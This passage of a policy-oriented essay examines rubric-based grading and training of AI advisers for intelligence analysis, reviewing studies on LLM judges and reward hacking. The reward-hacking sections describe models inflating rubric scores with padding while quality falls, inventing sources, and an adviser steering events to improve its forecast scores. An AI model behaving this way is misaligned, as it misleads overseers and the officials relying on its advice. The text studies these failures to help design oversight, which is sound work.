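| Everything | 65% |
| Everything except the official's report | 64% |
| Everything except the satellite images | 41% |
| Everything except a newspaper column predicting a closure | 47% |

The report relied on the images and on a newspaper column it never mentioned, and hardly at all on the official. A grader who read only the text would have given it good marks for sourcing.

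This method can miss the model's reliance on information that appears in two reports, because removing either one may change nothing, so the grader must also remove them together. It also can't remove what the model learned in training. If the model rates closures as common because its training data included a lot about one famous case, no document in the file will show that. Replacing the country's name with another while keeping the facts the same would catch some of these influences. All of this takes many runs for each report, but computer time is cheaper than a panel of graders.

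An agency that wants to rely on AI analysis should therefore keep the prompt, the documents retrieved and the model version along with the finished analysis, and be able to run the system again. Britain already requires an audit trail for human analysts, and ICD 505's rules on auditing and tracing data serve a similar purpose. However, the US directive requires traceability only "to the maximum extent practicable", which a busy agency could interpret loosely.

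### A scorecard for AI systems

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) applies ICD 203 to AI. It came out of a Department of Homeland Security programme that brings together officials and private companies. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) adapts the department's form for grading human analysis so that reviewers can score an AI system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each of the nine standards.

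Their main example is a system that sorts many documents into topics, then gives each topic a title and a summary. It could earn a "good" on Standard 3 if it showed how many reports each summary came from, linked to them, and had documentation explaining the assumptions behind its data and design. It would do badly on Standard 4 if it offered no alternative topics or summaries when the data were noisy or incomplete. An image-recognition system would do badly in the same way if it named one object in a blurred photograph without suggesting what else it could be.

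MAST usually grades the system and its documentation rather than each report. One evaluation therefore covers thousands of outputs, but a system with excellent documentation can still produce a bad summary. Under Standard 8, the scorecard follows ICD 203 and mainly assesses whether the system states its judgments clearly, so a high score does not mean that the judgments are right. Blasch and colleagues describe the three cases in the 2021 paper as notional, so the cases illustrate the scorecard but do not test whether it works.

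Salehi and colleagues ran such a test in a validation study published in 2024. They built two tools, one for checking people's identities and one for summarizing text, and designed one version of each to score low on MAST and another to score high. Professionals with relevant experience used the tools. They generally gave the high versions higher scores, and people who scored a tool higher also trusted it more. But the researchers cautioned that higher scores might not mean that people and the tool performed better together.

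That combination is worrying because Blasch and colleagues designed the scorecard partly to increase trust in AI, and more trust is an improvement only when the system is trustworthy. If users trust a well-documented tool more but make no fewer mistakes with it, they may be checking its output less. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people gave both ratings, and someone who likes a tool will tend to rate everything about it highly. A better study would plant errors in some outputs and test whether a scorecard helps users trust the good outputs more and the bad ones less.

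### IARPA's REASON programme

In REASON, by contrast, the analyst writes the draft and the AI system comments on it. IARPA's *REASON Proposers' Day* (2022) describes the aim as using AI "not to do the analysis but to help analysts do it even better". The call for proposals followed in March 2023. *IARPA Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* (Cooper, 2023) reports that IARPA wanted automated methods that would suggest additional evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning, and write comments to improve the argument. IARPA's *REASON* page adds that the system should help analysts work out which explanation has the strongest support.

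This arrangement avoids some of the problems with AI authorship. The analyst has to form a view before seeing the AI's conclusion, can check each suggested document, and can ignore a bad comment. The analyst also gets the comments while there is still time to revise the report, whereas ODNI grades reports only after publication.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* uses Curveball, the fabricator in the Iraq case, as its example. A tool that searched for contrary evidence might well have helped there, since analysts had discounted or ignored some of it. But evidence that Curveball was lying also failed to reach policymakers, and software can only point to documents it can access. If the warnings about a source are in another agency's restricted files, the tool will still rate the draft as well supported.

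IARPA does not appear to have published any results from REASON, so outsiders can't tell whether the comments help. As with TRACE, higher rubric scores alone would not show that the tool improves judgment. Researchers could run a more convincing test by giving the tool to half of a group of analysts and giving everyone the same problems, with known answers and a source who is lying. They could then count how many analysts in each half notice the lie and how many reach the right answer.

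## Can such rubrics be used to train and oversee AI advisers?

An agency could use a tradecraft rubric to audit an AI adviser's finished advice, to pick the highest-scoring of many drafts, or to train the system by rewarding high scores. An audit doesn't change what the model writes. Picking the highest-scoring draft favours whatever the rubric overrates, but only to the extent that it appears in the drafts by chance. Training changes the model, which can learn ways of scoring well that no ordinary draft would contain. A rubric that is good enough for an audit may therefore do harm when used for training.

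### How a score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward makes the successful ones more likely, has improved language models most in areas such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends the method to questions without a checkable answer, and treats a checkable question as a rubric with only one criterion. A language model acting as judge (an LLM judge) decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met:

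$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

In one common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question and the software compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose four drafts about the port of Kessa score 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The average is 0.65, so training makes the model more likely to write drafts like the last two and less likely to write drafts like the first two. Because only the differences within the group matter, training still reinforces the best-presented draft even if all four wrongly conclude that Marovia is bluffing.

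### Process supervision in mathematics

AI researchers distinguish *process supervision*, which gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, from *outcome supervision*, which gives it feedback only on the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on primary-school problems. Both produced about the same number of right answers, but a model trained directly on final answers made a reasoning error in 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with feedback on its steps. Outcome supervision had rewarded some right answers reached by bad reasoning, much as an agency might reward an analyst who misread the sources but guessed correctly.

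The people checking the steps often disagreed, even in primary-school arithmetic. The 12.4% is an average across raters. It would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if it counted when either did.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and found a clearer advantage for grading each step. People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model, and the researchers used these labels to train a *reward model*, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. They had it choose the best of 100 solutions to each of more than 220 recent exam questions. Its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also presents the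 method as a safety measure, because it trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse.

This supports training AI advisers on a rubric less strongly than it may seem to. Lightman and colleagues used the reward model only to choose among solutions. They deliberately did not train the solver on the reward model's ratings, so they could not find out whether the solver would learn to exploit errors in those ratings. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on such ratings can do this.

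Software could also check the answers to the mathematics problems, so the researchers could find solutions that their reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They had people label these, which concentrated the labelling on the reward model's mistakes. Nobody can find convincing but wrong advice about Marovia in this way until the port has closed or stayed open, and nobody can ever do so for a question such as whether sanctions would have worked better than a treaty.

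### Do LLM judges agree with experts?

LLM judges agree with people fairly well when the criteria are specific. In *LexRubric* (2026), an LLM judge and three legal experts agreed on an average of 79% of the items in rubrics for legal tasks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89% agreement and a kappa of 0.76, but two of its authors did the human grading.

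Agreement is lower on analytical and subjective criteria, which matter most in policy advice. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two LLM judges grading AI research reports disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only about 15% of those about listing items or depth. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares LLM judges with people on questions about culture. The judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other on the quality of the answer, but only 58% and 66% as well on two more subjective rubrics.

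Rewriting an unclear rubric may make AI judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewrote the criteria that five LLM judges disagreed about most. On one of three datasets, a set of summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On the other two, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. Greater agreement among an agency's AI judges is therefore not enough to show that they have become more accurate.

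Judges also have to decide what to do when criteria conflict. Suppose one draft about Kessa has better sourcing and alternatives, while another has better logic and explains the implications better. Which draft wins depends on how much each criterion counts, and ODNI's scale has no rule for choosing between them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told judges which of two answers was better on each criterion and instructed them to name no winner if the criteria conflicted. Six models without step-by-step reasoning named a winner anyway in 9% to 81% of conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same answer in both orders, its choice followed the majority of criteria, which the instructions had explicitly forbidden.

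Models that reasoned first almost never broke the rule. But when GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, read the actual answers and had no rule for trade-offs, it still picked a winner without stating its assumption in about 30% of conflicts. When such a model judges an AI adviser, the judge rather than the minister may be deciding how much caution matters compared with clarity. An agency can prevent some of this by writing down the weights or telling the judge to report conflicts.

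A judge cannot apply a criterion that the rubric leaves out. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had an AI system write rubrics for four legal due-diligence tasks and compared them with rubrics by senior professionals. The system's full list of candidate criteria covered 88% of the professionals' criteria. But the 60 it ranked highest covered only 35%, because it ranked recurring points higher, and a rare point can be the most important. The study is small, and a language model decided which criteria matched.

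Style can sway LLM judges too. In a test with artificial chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch's judge recognized 70% of the answers that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long, and it was generally lenient. *Xpertbench* (2026) warns that judges may also reward writing that resembles their own, but it doesn't measure this.

Rubrics also reward the appearance of expertise. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the rubric reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. An agency could run the same test on its own rubric in a day. If deleting the main judgment from a report about Kessa doesn't lower its score,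 the agency shouldn't train anything on that score.

### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

Even a weak rubric can be useful for choosing among drafts. Suppose that scores and true quality both follow a normal distribution, and that the correlation between them is 0.3. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected quality of a draft with score $s$ is:

$$E[\text{quality} \mid s] = 0.3\,s$$

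The highest of 100 random scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen draft should be about 0.75 standard deviations better than average in quality:

| Number of drafts | Average gain in score | Average gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

The chosen draft would be better than a randomly picked one about 71% of the time. This improvement is worth the extra computer time, although most of the increase in score would not reflect better quality. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, as nobody has published the actual correlation between ICD 203 scores and accuracy. If it were zero, the agency would gain nothing however many drafts it generated.

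The calculation also assumes that the drafts are ordinary ones, like those on which someone measured the correlation. Training breaks this assumption. To see how, split the score into quality and *padding*, meaning anything that raises the score without improving the advice, such as extra headings and stock caveats:

$$\text{score} = 0.3 \times \text{quality} + 0.954 \times \text{padding}$$

If quality and padding are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, this gives exactly the correlation of 0.3. The best of 100 drafts then has more of both. But a model in training can increase padding alone, which is usually easier than learning to understand Marovia. The padding may also do damage, for instance by burying the main judgment. In the last row below, each unit of padding lowers quality by 0.2:

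| How the score rose by 2.51 | Change in padding | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 100 ordinary drafts | +2.39 | +0.75 |
| Training that adds only padding | +2.63 | 0 |
| Training that adds harmful padding | +2.81 | −0.56 |

An overseer who sees only the scores cannot tell these cases apart.

### Experiments in which scores rose and quality didn't

Several experiments in 2026 produced this result, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. They separated two possible causes: a judge that misapplies the rubric and a rubric with the wrong criteria.

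To study the first cause, they regularly took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that a panel of three much stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weaker judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. Typically the judge had accepted an answer that met only half of a criterion, assumed something that wasn't in the answer, or treated a mention of the right topic as the right claim. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

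A better judge didn't solve the problem, though. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% on errors and other things it should avoid. Listing every way an answer could mislead is almost impossible, while listing facts that belong in a good one is easy. ODNI's criteria have a similar bias, since most of them concern whether a report contains something, such as source descriptions, alternatives, implications or a comparison with earlier judgments.

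In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a small model on medical rubrics raised its score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate, physician-written criteria for whether an answer gets the decision right for the patient. The trained model's answers were four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to see a doctor.

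Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that training on a rubric can improve a model at first and harm it later. They scored a model every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. An agency that watched only the training score would have kept training well past the best version of the model. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality measured by the rubric fell steadily while the total score rose.

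Language models did most of the judging in these studies, including the "independent" judging. These models may share errors, although the three strong models in Mahmoud and colleagues' panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. The trained models were small, and none of the experiments involved policy advice.

The result may also depend on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when models were trained on creative and practical writing, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained version. In science, two judges reached opposite conclusions. Policy advice is probably more like medicine than creative writing, because a long, well-organized answer is worthless if it gets the central decision wrong. This is a guess that should be tested.

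### Making a rubric harder to game

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a remedy similar to Mark Burgman's suggestion that no report should count as excellent without excellent logic. The remedy groups related criteria and gives credit only if the answer meets all of them and avoids a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the rubric score, but 36.8 was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

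Another remedy is to make the criteria less predictable. Yang and colleagues removed a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would raise the score every time. Removing about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Quality still declined after its peak, but more slowly.

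Designers can also test a rubric before using it by trying to game it. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one model write answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and had another check whether they did. At first, 46.4% of these attempts succeeded. After the researchers revised the rubric's wording, for example by saying what should not earn credit, 36.0% did. Agreement among the judges hardly changed, so an agency that tracked only agreement would have missed both the weakness and the improvement.

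All three remedies help, but none comes close to making a rubric safe to optimize without limit, so an agency needs evidence from outside the rubric.

### A combined design

One reasonable design would combine the rubric with several independent graders, source checks by people, consistency tests, and accuracy scores for short-term forecasts. Each part catches faults the others miss. If three checks each miss 40% of serious faults independently of one another, about 6% of those faults get past all three, compared with 40% if the checks all miss the same ones. Nobody appears to have tested such a combination on policy advice, so an agency should test each part before relying on it.

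**Several graders.** Averaging reduces random error, but only as far as the graders make different mistakes. If the errors of $k$ equally good graders have an average correlation of $r$, the panel is worth this many independent graders:

$$k_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.6$, five graders provide about as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand provide less than 1.7 would, so five copies of one model make a poor panel. An agency should use models from different developers and some people who don't answer to the official who wants the advice. It can measure $r$ by planting errors in a set of reports and checking how often the graders miss the same ones.

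At least one panel should never take part in training or in choosing drafts, because a grader's approval is weak evidence of quality once the adviser has learned to satisfy that grader. This panel should sometimes compare new and old versions of the adviser without a rubric, since this is how Mahmoud and colleagues discovered that quality had fallen. If the panel's ratings begin to drop while the training score rises, the agency should stop training.

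**Source checks.** People should open the cited documents and confirm that they support the claims. If inventing one source would raise a draft's reward from 0.6 to 0.8, and getting caught would reduce it to zero, inventing the source lowers the average reward only if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. A checker who looks at five of a report's 25 claims has a 20% chance of finding one invented source, which is too low. Checking seven claims raises the chance to 28%, just above the threshold.

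Training involves too many drafts for people to check like this. If they checked only one draft in 100, the chance of catching the invented source would be about 0.3%, and training would strongly reward inventing it. Software would have to do the routine checks in training, such as whether a document exists and contains a quotation, while people concentrated on advice that will reach a minister. To test the human checkers, an agency could plant claims that slightly misstate a real source and count how many they find.

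Consistency tests check that the adviser gives compatible answers to reworded questions and doesn't change its estimate because it learns what the minister hopes to hear. These tests work better as a condition for releasing advice than as a reward, because a model rewarded for consistency could answer 50% to everything. The agency should also keep writing new versions of the questions, in case the adviser has learned the old ones. It should do the same for tests that remove a piece of evidence to see whether the conclusion changes. Those tests matter because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

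To test this part, the agency could train one version of the adviser to agree with officials and see whether the tests detect it.

**Accuracy scores.** Someone other than the adviser should draw clear forecasts from each piece of advice and score them when the outcomes are known. The Brier score suits this because a forecaster can't improve its expected score by misreporting what it believes. If the true probability is $p$ and the adviser states $f$, the expected score is:

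$$E[\text{Brier}] = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

This is lowest when $f = p$. The adviser could still lower the first term by choosing easy questions, so someone else should choose them. The agency should also compare the adviser with other forecasters on the same questions.

An adviser can also lower the first term by giving advice that changes events. If there is a 65% chance that Marovia closes the port, even a forecaster who gives exactly that probability expects a score of about 0.23. If the adviser persuades Tovia to make a threat that raises the chance to 97%, the expected score falls to 0.03. A system trained on accuracy might learn to favour advice that makes events more predictable, without anyone intending this. It is safer to train on forecasts of events that the government receiving the advice can't easily influence.

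After a few hundred pieces of advice, the agency would know whether advice that scores high on the rubric contains more accurate forecasts. If it doesn't, the agency should stop using the rubric to choose drafts, though it might still use it to check clarity and sourcing.

Some evidence supports combining measures of process and accuracy. Human forecasters judged on both did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone, and explained themselves better. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based training, describes work in which using checkable rewards for some questions and rubric rewards for others produced better results than using either alone.

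An agency could test what each check contributes by planting one serious fault in each of several hundred pieces of advice, such as an invented source, a missing option, an overconfident forecast or a conclusion bent to please the minister. It would run the full set of checks on the advice, then repeat the run with each check left out in turn. A check that catches nothing the others miss isn't worth keeping.

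### How well does AI forecast, and how far ahead?

The accuracy scores help only if they are relevant to the advice a government needs. AI has become a serious forecaster on short-term questions. In October 2025, expert human forecasters still outscored the best model on ForecastBench, but the benchmark's trend suggested that models would match them in late 2026, give or take about a year. Before adopting a system, an agency should still test it on its own kind of question.

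Skill over months may not carry over to strategy over years. One reason is that errors too small to notice in the short run can grow. Suppose that the true chance of a war between Marovia and Tovia is 2% in any month in which they are still at peace, and an adviser puts it at 1%:

| Period | True chance of war | Adviser's estimate | Addition to expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2% | 1% | 0.0001 |
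| Five years | 70% | 45% | 0.06 |

The monthly error is very hard to detect, since 100 such forecasts would on average include two wars instead of one. Over five years, the same error is the difference between a war that is likely and one that probably won't happen. An adviser could therefore have an excellent short-term record and still be badly wrong about the question that should shape Tovia's defence budget.

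Short-term forecasts also reward the assumption that things will stay much as they are, which is usually right over a month but often wrong over a decade, as governments fall, technologies change and rivals respond to what the government does. There are few past cases of long-term forecasting to learn from, and the adviser may get no feedback before its developer replaces it.

The most important forecasts in strategic advice are often conditional. An adviser might say that war is 30% likely if Tovia expands its army and 50% likely if it doesn't. Tovia can do only one of these, so at least one forecast will never be scored. If Tovia expands its army and avoids war, the result doesn't show whether the 50% was accurate, though the adviser's recommendation depended on the difference between the two numbers.

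An agency can narrow this gap a little by asking the adviser to forecast intermediate signs. If the adviser expects a larger army to deter Marovia, it should be able to predict what Marovia will do with its own troops and budget in the first year. A wrong forecast would cast doubt on the reasoning behind the long-term advice, but a correct one would be weaker evidence in its favor, since several theories might have predicted the same budget.

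### When the adviser is more capable than its graders

AI advisers may come to understand some questions better than anyone who grades them. The best argument for still using rubrics is that checking an analysis is often easier than writing one. An official who would never have thought to look up the port company's berth sales can still confirm that they exist and that the adviser described them correctly. A rubric breaks a long argument into claims that people can check this way, and requires the adviser to give probabilities that people can later compare with what happened.

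The alternatives to a rubric may also be worse. A minister without one must still decide whether to trust the advice, and will probably rely on how convincing it sounds. A capable adviser may be better at sounding convincing than at anything else a grader could examine. Courts and company boards already supervise experts who know more than they do, partly by asking them to disclose their assumptions and answer a rival expert.

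The case against using such rubrics starts from van Gelder's point that grading the discussion of alternatives may be as hard as writing the report. If the adviser understands the subject much better than the grader, the grader will miss the adviser's most serious omissions. Training on the grader's scores then rewards advice that looks right to the grader, whether or not it is. Good advice may even score poorly, because a weaker grader can mistake a correct but unfamiliar argument for an error.

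The experiments on reward hacking are only partly reassuring, because the researchers detected the problem using stronger judges than the ones used in training. An agency with the most capable adviser in the world would have no stronger judge to use. Mahmoud and colleagues found that larger models exploited the training judge no more than small ones did. The share of newly accepted criteria that the panel of stronger judges rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at each of three model sizes. But even the largest of these models was far weaker than the panel, so the result provides little evidence about an adviser that is stronger than every grader.

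The researchers also found a warning sign that can be detected without a stronger judge. The model writes answers with access to the rubric, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are with and without it. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. With a weaker judge, this progress stalled or reversed at about the time the panel's ratings peaked. An agency could use this signal to decide when to stop training, but not to judge whether the advice is good, because it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, and the rubric may not capture what matters.

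Graders who know less than an AI adviser can still check its sources, arithmetic, clarity and short-term forecasts. They can't reliably judge whether it has considered the best options or weighed the evidence correctly, so a government shouldn't rely on high marks for those criteria when deciding whether to take a step it can't reverse. Where possible, it should take a smaller step first and see whether the adviser's forecasts about that step come true.

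An agency can study this problem now, before its AI advisers become more capable than its experts. It could give junior analysts advice on questions to which senior specialists know the answers, with a model arguing as persuasively as it can for the wrong option in half of the cases. Some analysts would grade the advice with a rubric and others without one. If the rubric helps them reject the bad advice, it helps people check an adviser more capable than they are. If it leads them to approve more bad advice because that advice scores well, the agency will have learned this without risking a real decision.
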